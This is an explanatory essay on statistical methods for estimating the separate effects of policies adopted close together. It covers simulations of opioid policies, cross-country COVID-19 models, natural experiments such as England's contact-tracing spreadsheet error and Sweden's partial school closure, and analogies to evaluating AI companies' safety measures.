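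Researchers less often trace the steps by which a measure works. Matthay and Glymour describe a test of this method on an American job training programme. Estimates based on who actually took up the training consistently matched the results of a randomised trial, while ordinary adjustment for differences between participants and others often did not. But the method requires data on every route by which a measure affects the outcome. Embedded evaluators may reduce incidents by finding flaws, making staff more careful, or changing what the company reports, and only the first is easy to count.

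The two package approaches don't estimate the separate effects of each policy. Strictness scores also usually assume, as Matthay and Glymour point out, that one more point has the same effect whichever policy it stands for. If publishing a safety plan and pausing a release each earned a company one point, the score would treat them as equally effective.

### Two invented policies in real data

Nobody knows the true effect of a real policy, so Griffin and colleagues tested methods on invented ones. They took the actual opioid death rate in each of the 50 American states from 1999 to 2016 (900 observations) and treated these as the rates without the invented policies. Then they picked 5 or 30 states at random, gave each two invented policies, and lowered the death rates by a chosen amount from the start dates on. In the main scenarios, the other states got neither policy. They repeated this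 5,000 times for each scenario, with the start dates 0–1, 3–4, 6–7 or 9–10 years apart.

Griffin and colleagues compared two models, running each with and without a term for the second policy. The first is the regression with place and date terms from the previous section, which economists call a two-way fixed effects model. The second, an autoregressive model, replaces the place terms with the previous year's death rate and estimates any change that occurs in the year a policy starts.

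RAND's *Concurrent Policies Simulation Tool* lets anyone explore these scenarios online. In one option, each policy cuts deaths by 10%, so the correct estimate for the first policy is 10%. With 30 adopting states, immediate effects and start dates in random order, Griffin and colleagues' results imply the following average estimates for the first policy when the analyst leaves out the second.

| Gap between start dates | Autoregressive model | Two-way fixed effects model |
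|---|---|---|
| 0–1 years | 18.2% | 19.0% |
| 3–4 years | 9.3% | 14.5% |

When the policies start within a year of each other, both models' estimates of the first policy's effect are nearly as large as the effect of the whole package. The two-way fixed effects estimate matches the formula for an omitted measure with a slope of 0.9, as in the earlier example.

When the two policies start three or four years apart, the autoregressive model is nearly right even though it ignores the second policy. It estimates the effect from the jump in the year the first policy starts, and the second policy starts years earlier or later. The other model compares all the years before a policy with all the years after it, so its estimate still includes much of the second policy's effect.

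When the analyst controls for the second policy, the autoregressive model's bias is below 2% at every gap, even 0–1 years. But its estimates vary much more at that shortest gap, and become stable only once the gap reaches three or four years. The two-way fixed effects model follows the same pattern, but its estimates are generally more biased and more variable. Controlling for the second policy therefore solves the problem of bias but not of imprecision, so an analyst may still conclude that a policy that works has no effect.

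These results assume that the policies start in random order. If one policy always comes first and the other follows within a year, the autoregressive model overestimates the first policy's effect by 11% to 23% and underestimates the second's by 6% to 24%, even when the regression includes both. The relative error is largest for small effects. It can reach 25% to 30% for a policy that cuts deaths by 5%, but is around 5% for one that cuts them by 20%. AI companies may well adopt measures in a fixed order, for example by always building filters before they let in outside evaluators.

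Gradual effects also make the estimates worse. When both policies took three years to reach full strength, the variance was eight times as large at the shortest gap and twice as large at the others, even though the analyst knew exactly how the effects built up. Adding five or ten states with only the first policy, and as many with only the second, reduced both bias and variance. Replacing some states that had both policies with states that had only one did not, presumably because fewer states then had each policy.

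### What a simulation can show

A simulation of this kind shows whether a method recovers a known answer under stated conditions, but not whether real data meet those conditions. Here the conditions favored the methods. Griffin and colleagues chose the adopting states at random, whereas real states with many overdoses may be more likely to pass laws to reduce them, as Stone and colleagues note. The simulation also included only two policies and gave each the same effect in every state, which rules out the contamination bias described in the previous section.

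Failures in these simulations are more informative than successes, because a method that can't recover the true effect when adopters are chosen at random is unlikely to do better when companies choose for themselves. A method that works in simulation may still fail on real data.

A newer simulation by Griswold, Griffin and colleagues (2026), *Assessing Bias and Precision in State Policy Evaluations*, used the same death rates but let the effects grow, fade or fluctuate over time. None of the seven methods compared was best in every case. Autoregressive methods gave relatively stable estimates but understated the uncertainty, so an analyst who relied on them would be overconfident.

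AI researchers have begun to simulate whole markets instead. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six AI companies, their customers and funders, and a regulator. In some runs, language models made the decisions of the companies, funders and regulator. So far the researchers have mainly varied the secrecy of benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. Keeping benchmarks private brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on ten of 13 benchmarks and further from it on three. Which benchmarks got worse depended partly on which others were in use. Dave and colleagues propose similar experiments on audits and transparency rules but report no results for them. Such experiments could show how two rules might interact, but the sizes of the effects would come from the modellers' assumptions.

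### From fifty states to a few companies

The opioid simulations used far more data than a study of frontier AI companies would have. The data covered 50 states over 18 years, and in the main scenarios at least 20 of those states never adopted either policy. Griffin and colleagues advise looking for gaps of at least three or four years between start dates when using the autoregressive model, and six or seven when using the other model. The measures in Anthropic's autumn package became public over about ten weeks, and few companies still lack similar measures.

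More frequent data could make up for some of this. The opioid figures are annual, so a three-year gap between start dates provides three observations. Monthly incident counts would provide as many in three months. But each count would contain much less information, because a company may have few or no recorded incidents in a month, while a state can have hundreds of opioid deaths in a year. The measures' effects would also have to appear within weeks.

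Suppose a company has 100 incidents in the year before a measure and 90 in the year after, with exposure and everything else unchanged. The 95% interval for the measure's effect, accounting only for chance, runs from a 32% cut to a 20% rise. If overlap with other measures raised the variance tenfold, as it would if they explained 90% of the variation in this one (an R² of 0.90), the interval would run from a 63% cut to a 121% rise.

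Researchers can check how serious the overlap problem is before they estimate any real effect. Griffin and colleagues have published their simulation code, which accepts other outcome data. An analyst could enter each company's incident counts, assign two invented measures with known effects to randomly chosen companies, set the start dates as close together as the real ones, and see how often a model recovers the effects. If the model can't recover them even when adoption is random, there is little point in using it on measures that the companies chose themselves.

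## Cross-country models of pandemic measures

Researchers who tried to separate the effects of real pandemic measures could not check their methods against known effects, as Griffin and colleagues could with the effects they had invented. The two best-known attempts came from a team at Imperial College London that included Seth Flaxman and Samir Bhatt, and from a team based mainly in Oxford. The Imperial team estimated that lockdown cut the reproduction number by 81%, while the Oxford team estimated that stay-at-home orders cut it by 13%.

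### Working backwards from deaths

Pandemic measures act on infections, which nobody can count directly. Early in 2020 most infected people never got a test, and the share who did kept changing, so the Imperial team relied on deaths. Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the number of infections and the impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, describe a model with three linked equations. The first gets from infections to deaths:

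expected deaths on day t = fatality ratio × sum over earlier days s of [infections(s) × π(t − s)]

The fatality ratio is the share of infected people who die, and π(t − s) is the probability that a death comes t − s days after the infection. The delay averages about 23 days, five from infection to symptoms and 18 from symptoms to death. If 1% of infected people die, 100 deaths on 10 April imply roughly 10,000 infections around 18 March.

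The second equation gets from earlier infections to new ones:

infections(t) = R(t) × sum over earlier days s of [infections(s) × g(t − s)]

Here R(t) is the reproduction number, not the incident rate from the earlier regression, and g describes how long people take to infect others, which is 6.5 days on average. If everyone took exactly 6.5 days and infections doubled in that time, the reproduction number would be 2. The full equation also accounts for people who can no longer catch the virus because they have already had it.

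The third equation brings in the measures:

R(t) = R0 × exp(−α₁·I₁(t) − α₂·I₂(t) − …)

R0 is the country's reproduction number before any measures, and I₁(t) shows whether measure 1 is in force, like A(i,t) in the earlier regression. Each measure multiplies the reproduction number by a fixed factor, so two measures that each halve it together reduce it to a quarter. An effect of α = 1.66 reduces the reproduction number by 81%.

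The computer runs these equations with many different values for the effects and the starting conditions, and gives more weight to values that reproduce the recorded deaths. The weights also depend on a prior, the range of effects that the modellers thought plausible beforehand.

On a log scale, the third equation is the regression from the section on theory, with a term for each place and each measure but no term for the date. If something else slowed the virus all over Europe in the second half of March, that slowdown would be included in the estimated effects of the measures. A date term would have dealt with this, but it would also have absorbed much of the information about the measures, because most countries acted in the same few weeks.

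The delay between infection and death is long and varies from person to person, with a standard deviation of about nine days under the model's assumptions. This makes it harder to tell from deaths when a measure took effect. A measure that halved transmission overnight would bend the death curve gradually over several weeks, and the bend from another measure started five days later would largely overlap with the first.

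Some quantities have to come from outside the data. Bhatt, Ferguson and colleagues (2020) warn in *Semi-Mechanistic Bayesian Modeling of COVID-19 with Renewal Processes* that without a good estimate of the fatality ratio, a model can attribute a fall in deaths either to the measures or to past infections having left fewer people for the virus to infect.

### The 81% for lockdown

The best-known version of the model appeared in *Nature* in 2020. It covers 11 European countries up to early May and five measures: closing schools, banning public events, telling people with symptoms to isolate, encouraging social distancing, and lockdown. All 11 countries took the first four, and all but Sweden locked down. Lockdown cut transmission by an estimated 81% (95% interval 75% to 87%), while the other four measures appeared to do little.

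The *Nature* paper acknowledges that, except for lockdown, the five measures came too close together for their individual effects to be identified. The team's technical description from April says the same. The *Nature* paper also estimates that the whole package averted 3.1 million deaths by early May.

Gustafsson, Jaldén and colleagues (2020) show in *Identifiability issues in estimating the impact of interventions on Covid-19 spread* that the effect of the whole package can be estimated more precisely than the effects of single measures. They rewrote the model as an ordinary regression and calculated the best precision possible from these start dates, even if infections were known. All the measures began within 22 days of each other, and most within a single week. As expected with collinearity, the smallest possible standard error for the sum of the five effects is 2.5 to 5 times smaller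 than for any single effect.

### Sweden

The reproduction number in Sweden also fell below 1 in the spring of 2020, without a lockdown. A model can't reproduce that if only lockdown has a large effect and every measure works equally well everywhere. The *Nature* version solved this by giving each country a separate extra effect for the last measure it adopted, which was the ban on public events in Sweden and lockdown in the other ten countries. The estimated effect of the ban was 71% in Sweden (interval 59% to 81%) and less than 2% in the other ten.

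Kristian Soltesz, Fredrik Gustafsson and other Swedish researchers ran the Imperial team's published code and drew attention to this result. They suspected that the model was attributing nearly all of the fall in each country to the last measure introduced, and tested this by changing which measure came last in the data. For Sweden, this took only small changes. The country banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March, and either date could count as the start of its events ban. It also moved older students online but kept primary schools open, which could be coded as a school closure or not. Gustafsson and colleagues report that, depending on such choices, the model attributed the fall in Sweden to the events ban, the school closure or the advice on social distancing, though it estimated no substantial effect for any of the three in other countries.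 They note that these estimates would imply a fortunate coincidence, in which lockdown happened in every country where it was effective and the one country without it had another measure that worked only there.

The extra effect also makes the model useless for decisions during an outbreak, because nobody knows at the time whether the latest measure will be the last.

Lockdown may still have had a large effect. In the ten countries that had one, it was the last measure adopted, so the estimate could reflect a powerful lockdown, the delayed effects of earlier measures, or growing public caution. The interval of 75% to 87% doesn't include this uncertainty, because the model assumes that measures take full effect at once and that nothing else changes the reproduction number.

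In a reply in *Nature*, Flaxman and colleagues defend partial pooling, in which each country has its own effects but the model pulls them towards a shared average. They argue that if the effects had to be identical everywhere, a single outlier like Sweden could distort the estimates for all 11 countries. The same argument appears in *Epidemia* (2021), a guide to the software that grew out of their model.

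In one of the guide's examples, all five effects can differ between countries. Lockdown still has the largest average effect, with the events ban second. In the more thorough of two computations, the interval for every measure except lockdown includes zero. The model again estimates a large effect of the events ban in Sweden. According to the guide, this is most probably an artefact, because something in the model has to account for Sweden's decline.

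The reply's point about outliers is reasonable, but it does not explain why the reproduction number fell in Sweden. Whatever caused that fall could also have lowered the number in the other ten countries. Partial pooling allows the model to treat Sweden as a special case. Whether that is right depends on how unusual Sweden was, which can't be determined from 11 countries.

### Three models, three answers about lockdown

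The Imperial team had built another model for the United States, in which the reproduction number depends on how much people move around. Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19*, applied both models to the same European countries, using Google's data on visits to shops, workplaces and stations. Judged by eye, both models fit the daily deaths about equally well. But their estimates of the reproduction number when lockdown began were very different, as the figures for six of the countries show.

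| Country | Measures model, day before lockdown | Measures model, at lockdown | Mobility model, at lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 3.25 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Germany | 3.68 | 0.73 | 1.02 |
| United Kingdom | 3.39 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| Italy | 2.90 | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| Spain | 4.29 | 0.67 | 1.78 |
| Belgium | 4.30 | 0.90 | 4.83 |

In the measures model, Denmark's epidemic was growing fast until lockdown stopped it, but in the mobility model it was already shrinking before lockdown. The mobility model puts the reproduction number just before lockdown below 1 in four of the ten countries that locked down, and between 1.0 and 1.3 in three more. It was higher in Belgium, France and Spain, where transmission still had to fall substantially.

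The measures model's estimate of lockdown's average effect also changed with the data. It was 80% in the original 11 countries, 73% after Chin and colleagues added Greece, the Netherlands and Portugal, and 64% when they extended the data to 12 July.

A third model included both the measures and mobility. With data to early May, its interval for the effect of lockdown in a country where nothing else had yet changed would run from an 11% rise in the reproduction number to a 97% cut. Chin and colleagues correctly describe this result as not statistically significant, but such a wide interval is little evidence that lockdown failed. With data to July, the same calculation gives a cut of between 11% and 61%.

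The December 2020 preprint concluded that the claimed benefits of lockdown "appear grossly exaggerated". The published version, *Effect Estimates of COVID-19 Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions* (2021), instead describes lockdown's impact as uncertain and highly dependent on the model used, which fits the results better.

The ranking of the models depends on how researchers compare them. Chin and colleagues favour the mobility model because it scores best on standard metrics of fit. But unlike the measures model, it also contains a term that can change from week to week to follow the data, so its better score may have little to do with mobility. Bhatt and colleagues first estimated the reproduction number from deaths alone, without using the dates when measures began, and then tried to explain it with measures, mobility, or both. Mobility alone explained it far less well than measures alone,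 and lockdown had the largest effect whether or not they controlled for mobility.

Mobility is also awkward to control for. Lockdown works partly by keeping people at home, so holding mobility constant removes part of lockdown's effect from the estimate. But people may also stay at home out of fear, and then the estimate from a model without mobility wrongly includes the effect of their caution. Chin and colleagues found that in most countries mobility began to fall before the first lockdown, which could reflect fear, the earlier measures, or both.

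Bhatt and colleagues estimated that lockdown cut the reproduction number by 18% through its effect on mobility, with a 95% interval of 12% to 44%. They also put the probability that there is any such effect at 90%. The interval and the probability can't both be right, because a 95% interval entirely above zero implies a probability of at least 95%.

### Forty-one countries

Data from more countries provide more combinations and orders of measures to compare. Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, collected data on 34 European and seven other countries from 22 January to 30 May 2020. Two researchers independently looked up the start dates of each country's measures and then resolved any conflicts, because the public databases they tried had gaps and wrong dates. They ended each country's analysis when its government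 first lifted a measure, since a school that reopens with smaller classes differs from a school before the pandemic.

"Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19" built on the Imperial model but used confirmed cases as well as deaths. Its model let all the effects vary between countries and treated the delays as uncertain rather than fixed. It didn't need a fatality ratio, because it was meant to estimate only how fast infections grew, not how many there were.

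| Measure | Cut in the reproduction number | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gatherings limited to 1,000 people | 23% | 0% to 40% |
| Gatherings limited to 100 people | 34% | 12% to 52% |
| Gatherings limited to 10 people | 42% | 17% to 60% |
| Some high-risk businesses closed | 18% | 8% rise to 40% cut |
| Most non-essential businesses closed | 27% | 3% rise to 49% cut |
| Schools and universities closed | 38% | 16% to 54% |
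| Stay-at-home order, on top of the rest | 13% | 5% rise to 31% cut |

The figures for gatherings and businesses are cumulative, so the 42% for a limit of ten people includes the effect of the looser limits. The intervals are wide partly because they cover differences between countries as well as uncertainty about the average.

Brauner and colleagues argue that they could separate most of these effects because the measures did not overlap completely. For an average pair of measures, one was in force without the other on 504 country-days (a country-day is one day in one country). The lowest figure was 148, for the limits on gatherings of 1,000 and 100 people. These totals overstate the amount of independent evidence. Across 41 countries, 504 country-days come to about 12 days per country, and 12 consecutive days in Austria, for example, are not independent observations, because whatever else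 was happening there at the time affects all of them.

The researchers' other evidence is better. The errors in their separate estimates were only weakly correlated, whereas measures that overlap too much produce strongly correlated errors. The estimates also changed little when the researchers altered the data or assumptions.

Brauner and colleagues could not separate the effect of closing schools from that of closing universities, because most countries closed both on the same day or in quick succession. Only Iceland and Sweden closed universities alone, and two countries are too few for a separate estimate, so they report a joint effect. They point out that in studies with no data on universities, the "school closure" effect is likely to include the effect of closing universities. They also could not tell whether closures worked by keeping pupils apart or by convincing parents that the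 situation was serious.

They repeated the analysis under 206 alternative conditions to see how far the results depended on their choices. The joint effect of closing schools and universities exceeded 35% in 96% of these conditions, and the effect of limiting gatherings to ten people exceeded 35% in 99%. The effect of stay-at-home orders stayed below 17.5% in 96%.

These percentages depend on which conditions Brauner and colleagues chose to test. Of the 206 conditions, 125 varied the assumed delays between infection, further infection, confirmation and death, and another 42 changed which countries were in the dataset, mostly by dropping one at a time. Only three changed the structure of the model, and 14 tested for unrecorded influences. The 96% figure therefore mainly shows that the results don't depend much on the assumed delays or the choice of countries. But they also report that the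 trends held within each group of tests, which is more informative than the overall percentage.

### Why 13% and 81% are answers to different questions

Countries in this dataset had almost always closed schools and most businesses, and banned all but the smallest gatherings, before or when they issued a stay-at-home order. The 13% is therefore the order's additional effect beyond those measures. The Imperial team had no separate categories for business closures or strict limits on gatherings, so their "lockdown" category includes those as well as stay-at-home orders.

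Brauner and colleagues estimate that limiting gatherings to ten people cuts the reproduction number by 42%, closing most businesses cuts what remains by 27%, and a stay-at-home order cuts what is left after that by 13%. Together, the three measures cut it by 63%, so the wider definition of lockdown accounts for most of the gap between 13% and 81%, but not all of it.

Closing schools and universities as well brings the total cut to 77%, which matches the Oxford team's own estimate for the full package (interval 67% to 85%). The two teams nearly agree about the measures' combined effect. They disagree mainly about schools, since closing them has little effect in the Imperial model and a large effect in the Oxford one.

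*What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, discusses a study that compared countries with strict measures to Sweden and South Korea. The study found no clear benefit from mandatory stay-at-home orders and business closures beyond that of milder measures. The post points out that an order to stay at home may change little if people are already doing so. It quotes Flaxman, who objects that the media report such studies as showing no effect when they are often inconclusive. Bhatt adds that this study ignored the overlap between measures and relied on case counts from countries with very different testing.

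A small additional effect can still matter a lot. The average reproduction number before any measures was 3.3. By the Oxford estimates, all the measures except the stay-at-home order would reduce it to about 0.87, and adding the order would reduce it to 0.75. If people infect others about five days after catching the virus, infections halve every 24 days at 0.87 and every 12 days at 0.75. The order would therefore have doubled the speed of the decline, despite its small effect in the ranking.

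The estimate for the package is more useful to a government that has done nothing yet. *Estimating the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 transmission in the Netherlands* (Backer, Klinkenberg and colleagues, 2025) estimates the overall effect of successive sets of Dutch measures, because interactions between measures, growing immunity, new variants and the seasons all complicate comparisons over a longer period.

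### Eight versions of the model

Several members of the Oxford team also tested how much their results depended on the model's structure. *How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?* (Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues, 2020) compared eight model variants on data from the same 41 countries.

| Variant | Main feature |
|---|---|
| Default | Multiplicative effects, with random noise in the growth of infections |
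| Additive effects | Each measure removes a fixed share of the original transmission |
| Different effects | Effects vary between countries |
| Noisy R | Noise in the reproduction number instead of the growth rate |
| Renewal | New infections calculated from all recent ones, as in the Imperial model |
| Deaths-only renewal | The same, without case data |
| Imperial | Deaths-only renewal without noise |
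| Default without noise | The default with only reporting noise |

Nobody knows the true effects, so Sharma and colleagues judged the variants in other ways, including by how well they predicted new data. They fitted each variant without six of the countries, then gave it the first 14 days of data from those countries and compared its forecasts with what happened next.

In their other test, they deleted one measure at a time, such as school closures, from the data, re-estimated the effects of the rest, and recorded how much the estimates changed. If deleting a known measure makes the others look much more effective, an influence that nobody recorded could do the same. They also ran the test in reverse by adding measures from an Oxford database, such as travel bans and public information campaigns.

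Variants with transmission noise, which lets the spread of the virus speed up or slow down at random from day to day, did better on both tests. Without this noise, every lasting bend in the curve has to come from one of the measures, because reporting errors affect only the day on which they occur. If the curve bends when no government has acted, transmission noise can account for the bend as chance or the effect of something unrecorded. It can also absorb a change in testing. If a country suddenly detects 20% more of its infections, a single random jump of 20% accounts for all the higher counts that follow.

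The Imperial variant has no transmission noise, which is a second reason, besides Sweden, to be wary of its estimates for individual measures. Sharma and colleagues dropped both variants without noise and compared the remaining six under a wide range of data and assumptions. Closing schools and universities was consistently among the most effective measures, and stay-at-home orders and mask mandates were among the least effective. The variants agreed less about gatherings, and the two renewal variants with noise gave quite different estimates for limiting gatherings to 100 people.

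### What the estimates are averages of

All of these models simplify. Most assume that a measure works equally well everywhere, and nearly all that it works equally well whatever else is in force. Sharma and colleagues proved what the estimate means when those assumptions are false. For the variant with noise in the reproduction number, the estimated effect α of a measure satisfies

exp(−α) = (geometric mean of the actual R) / (geometric mean of the R predicted without the measure)

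where both means cover only the days and countries in which the measure was in force. The estimate is therefore an average additional effect, taken over the situations in which governments used the measure.

Suppose a stay-at-home order halves the reproduction number from 3 to 1.5 in a country with no other measures, but reduces it by only 10%, from 1.2 to 1.08, in a country with many. The formula gives an effect of 33% if the data contain equal numbers of days from each country, but 15% if nine days in ten come from the country with many measures. The order has the same effect within each country in both datasets, so the estimates differ only because the mix of days differs.

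A second theorem covers the default variant, which gives more weight to days on which the reproduction number would otherwise have been high. In the example with equal numbers of days, its estimate would be 35% instead of 33%. The difference is small here, but it shows that two sound models can give different estimates of an effect because they average it differently.

The theorems explain why mask mandates rank so low. In these data, governments introduced mandates only when several other measures were already in force, so the estimate can't show what effect a mandate would have in a crowded city with no other restrictions.

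Both theorems take the effects of the other measures as given. But the model estimates all the effects at once, so an error in one estimate carries over to the others. If the model overestimates the effect of school closures, it will predict too low a reproduction number without a stay-at-home order, and so underestimate the order's effect. The theorems therefore don't rule out the contamination that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe, which can arise in this way.

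### Why agreement between similar models is weak evidence

The variants with noise mostly agree, but their agreement tests only the assumptions on which they differ. All eight use the same countries and the same start dates, and none has a date term for changes common to all countries. The noise doesn't make up for the missing term, because it is separate for each country and day.

Suppose that closing schools cut the reproduction number by 10%, and that in the same week people everywhere voluntarily became more careful, which cut what remained by 30%. The combined cut would be 37%. Every variant would attribute almost all of it to school closures, which is close to what Brauner and colleagues found. The figures in this example are invented, and closing schools may well have had a large effect, but the variants would agree just as closely either way.

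Sharma and colleagues explain in their *Supplementary material for ‘How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions’* that an unrecorded influence causes this kind of error if it began during the study and at about the same time as a measure, as a surge of public caution would. An influence that was present throughout does not distort the estimates, because it becomes part of a country's starting level. If an influence's timing is unrelated to the measures, it distorts the estimates only slightly, because the model treats it as noise.

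Hiding measures one at a time can't rule this out. In the example, public caution is missing from the data both before and after the researcher hides a measure, so comparing the two results can't reveal its effect. The test shows how much an unrecorded influence would distort the results if it resembled the recorded measures. According to the supplement, the results would probably be less stable if the influence were stronger than the measures or more closely tied to their timing, and a large voluntary change in behaviour could be both.

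More sensitivity tests don't remove the problem of unrecorded influences. *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19*, a study of Europe's second wave, checked its estimates under 86 conditions, including several that allowed for such influences, and still notes that no one can model every factor that affects transmission.

A method with different weaknesses provides a better check on an estimate. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* applied three methods to the same American data. Methods that did not explicitly compare places with and without a measure tended to give larger estimates of its effect, because people were also changing their behaviour voluntarily at the time. Difference-in-differences, which does make this comparison, also generally gave smaller estimates than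 earlier studies that used other methods, although those studies covered different areas.

An analysis of AI incidents would run the same risk. If five teams used the same incident database and the same list of start dates, they could all credit embedded evaluators with an improvement that came from a new generation of models released that month. Rerunning the analysis with each recorded measure left out in turn would take little effort and be worth doing, and large shifts in the estimates would be a clear warning. Small shifts would give only limited reassurance, because new models arrive every few weeks and may affect incidents more than any measure on the list.

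## Pandemic natural experiments and randomised trials

A few researchers avoided the overlap between pandemic measures by finding a place where one measure varied and the rest did not. In a natural experiment, an accident or an unrelated rule decides who gets a measure, roughly as a lottery would. People with and without the measure live under the same laws, hear the same news and face the same virus, so none of these can explain a difference between them. The researcher doesn't need to model the other measures or even list them. The result is the effect of adding the measure to those already in force.

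### The spreadsheet error in England

In the autumn of 2020, English laboratories sent positive tests to Public Health England, a government agency, which passed them on to contact tracers. The tracers asked each infected person whom they had met and told those contacts to stay at home for 14 days. But the agency moved the data in an old Excel format with a limit of 65,536 rows, and the software cut off the rest. Between 25 September and 2 October, 15,841 cases, or 15% to 20% of all new cases, did not reach the tracers on time. The infected people still got their results, but about 48,000 of their contacts heard nothing until staff discovered the error.

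*Does Contact Tracing Work?* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2020) used this error to estimate the effect of prompt tracing. Relative to their population, some of England's 315 districts lost far more cases than others. The government did not publish the losses by district, so Fetzer and Graeber reconstructed them for tests taken from 20 to 27 September by subtracting the cases already public on 2 October from the final count in November. Normally about 95% of positive tests appeared in the public data within five days, but during the error the share fell to about 60%. They identified 7,242 late referrals, less than half of the total, because the error is harder to distinguish from ordinary delays for later tests.

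Fetzer and Graeber then used difference-in-differences on daily data from July to the end of October, allowing districts with different infection rates in mid-September to follow different trends afterwards. Each late referral in a district was associated with about 25 additional cases over the next six weeks. Depending on the analysis, they estimate that the error caused between 126,836 and 185,188 extra infections in England and between 1,521 and 2,049 extra deaths. The lower figure for infections is more than a fifth of all those recorded in the period. They advise against taking the sizes of these estimates at face value, since infections spread between districts and do not grow linearly.

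The estimate is causal only if chance decided which districts lost the most cases, and Fetzer and Graeber tested this in several ways. Late referrals were unrelated to earlier trends in infections, and controlling for 55 characteristics of the districts, such as jobs, age and commuting, barely changed the results. They also matched districts into 157 pairs with similar epidemics. Adur and Watford formed one pair, but Adur lost 6.3 cases per 100,000 people and Watford lost 3.4. Comparing districts within pairs gave estimates similar to the original. Finally, they counted late cases for tests taken on other dates, when there were only ordinary delays. Late cases predicted later growth in infections only for dates around the error.

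A serious threat remains. If infections took off in a district in the last week of September, it would have lost more cases to the spreadsheet error and also had more infections in October, even with perfect tracing. There is some reason to worry about this, because districts with many late referrals already had clearly more cases in the week of 21 September, although the first referrals went missing only on the 25th. Fetzer and Graeber's best answer is to use the share of cases lost instead of the number, since the share does not automatically rise with the size of an outbreak. The results were similar, though the share is a noisy measure in districts with few cases.

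*Does Contact Tracing Work?*, a Johns Hopkins review of the study, calls the evidence strong but notes that nobody knows why the error hit some areas harder. It also questions the figure of 25 infections per late referral, because each infected person had only about three contacts outside the home. The figure may be high partly because Fetzer and Graeber identified only 7,242 of the 15,841 late referrals. Districts that lost many cases early in the error probably lost many later too, so the infections attributed to the identified referrals may include some caused by the rest. Dividing the extra infections among all 15,841 referrals gives 8 to 12 each. But the estimated total would then already include the effect of the unidentified referrals, and would not be the underestimate that Fetzer and Graeber take it to be.

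### The same error, case by case

*Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event* (Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues, 2023) used the official list of lost records to compare 15,285 people on it with 43,742 others who tested positive around the same time and whose records were not lost. Tracing took six days from the test in the first group and three in the second. The error therefore delayed tracing by three days on average, so neither study can show what would happen without any tracing.

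Most people infected by the original patients had probably caught the virus before tracing could have reached them. The delay mattered more for the contacts those people then met, because those people didn't know to stay at home. Among these second-round contacts, 7.9% of those outside the household became infected in the delayed group, compared with 5.9% in the other group. But nearly four in five second-round contacts lived with the person who had exposed them, and advice to isolate does little inside a home. Across all second-round contacts, the rates were 5.8% and 5.7%. Hospital admissions were also nearly the same, and deaths were too rare to compare.

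A difference of two percentage points among the 1,388 second-round contacts outside the household comes to about 28 infections, far fewer than 126,836. The two studies probably err in opposite directions. Findlater and colleagues counted only contacts whom people reported to the tracers, and followed them for two rounds of infection, while the district figures include everyone and all later rounds. The error may also have affected their comparison group. Fetzer and Graeber report that the share of contacts reached within a day fell from over 80% to just over 60% and took weeks to recover, so the backlog may have slowed tracing for everybody. However, Findlater and colleagues point out that infections were already rising faster in some regions than in others, which could inflate the district estimates.

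Prompt tracing probably prevented some infections, but the individual records make the larger totals hard to believe. The disagreement is only about the size of the effect. Lockdowns and school closures don't explain the difference, because the error changed little apart from tracing. It also lowered the published case counts, which could have made people less careful, but controlling for mobility left Fetzer and Graeber's estimates unchanged. A bug that switched off one misuse filter for some of an AI company's customers would allow a similar comparison, if the company knew which customers the bug had affected.

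### Sweden's partial school closure

Most countries closed all their schools within days of taking other measures. Sweden moved its upper secondary schools, for pupils aged about 17 to 19, to online teaching on 18 March 2020, but kept lower secondary schools open for those aged about 14 to 16. *School closures and SARS-CoV-2. Evidence from Sweden's partial school closure* (Vlachos, Hertegård and Svaleryd, 2020) linked the whole population's school, family and health records. It compared parents whose youngest child was in the last year of lower secondary school with parents whose youngest was in the first year of upper secondary school, 166,630 people in all. It also compared teachers at the two kinds of school, and the teachers' partners.

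The table gives the odds of infection for people exposed to open schools, relative to those exposed to closed ones. Because infections were rare, an odds ratio of 1.17 means about 17% more infections.

| Group | Positive tests (95% interval) | Diagnoses by doctors (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | 1.17 (1.03 to 1.32) | 0.94 (0.77 to 1.14) |
| Teachers | 2.01 (1.52 to 2.67) | 2.01 (1.45 to 2.79) |
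| Teachers' partners | 1.29 (1.00 to 1.67) | 1.04 (0.70 to 1.52) |

People connected to open schools may have been quicker to get a test, which would bias the results. Tests were scarce at the time and went mainly to care workers and people with severe symptoms, which limits this bias. The result for teachers clearly holds up when checked against doctors' diagnoses. The result for parents does not, although diagnoses were rarer and the estimate is less precise.

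The other threat is age, because older teenagers may infect their parents more easily than younger ones, which would hide some of the harm from open schools. Vlachos and colleagues therefore relied on adjacent school years. When they included all pupils from year 7 to year 12, the effect on parents fell from 1.05 extra cases per 1,000 to 0.20, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They plausibly attribute the drop to the wider age gap, but this means the finding for parents depends on a narrow comparison.

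They calculate that closing lower secondary schools would have prevented about 620 detected cases among parents, teachers and partners, out of 53,482 nationwide. They call this a lower bound and conclude that the schools contributed little to overall transmission. But parents with children in open schools lived in the same towns as parents with children in closed ones. An infection that spread from an open school through a town could reach both groups, and comparing them would not reveal it. Johns Hopkins' *The effects of school closures on SARS-CoV-2 among parents and teachers* (2021) makes a similar objection, that claiming a minor overall effect requires an estimate of spread beyond the household.

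For the same reason, the Swedish result does not directly contradict Brauner and colleagues' estimate that closing schools and universities cut the reproduction number by 38%. A cut of that size, sustained over five rounds of infection, would reduce new infections to 9% of what they would otherwise have been, and both groups of Swedish parents would have benefited.

The Swedish data do help explain how closures work, which the cross-country model could not. Parents in both groups heard the same alarming news, so the 17% reflects their children's contacts at school rather than the signal that a closure sends. If sharing a home with a pupil at an open school raises a parent's risk by only about a sixth, keeping pupils of that age apart is unlikely to account for most of a 38% cut. The rest would have to come from universities, other age groups, parents who stayed at home or became frightened,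 or changes that the model wrongly attributed to schools.

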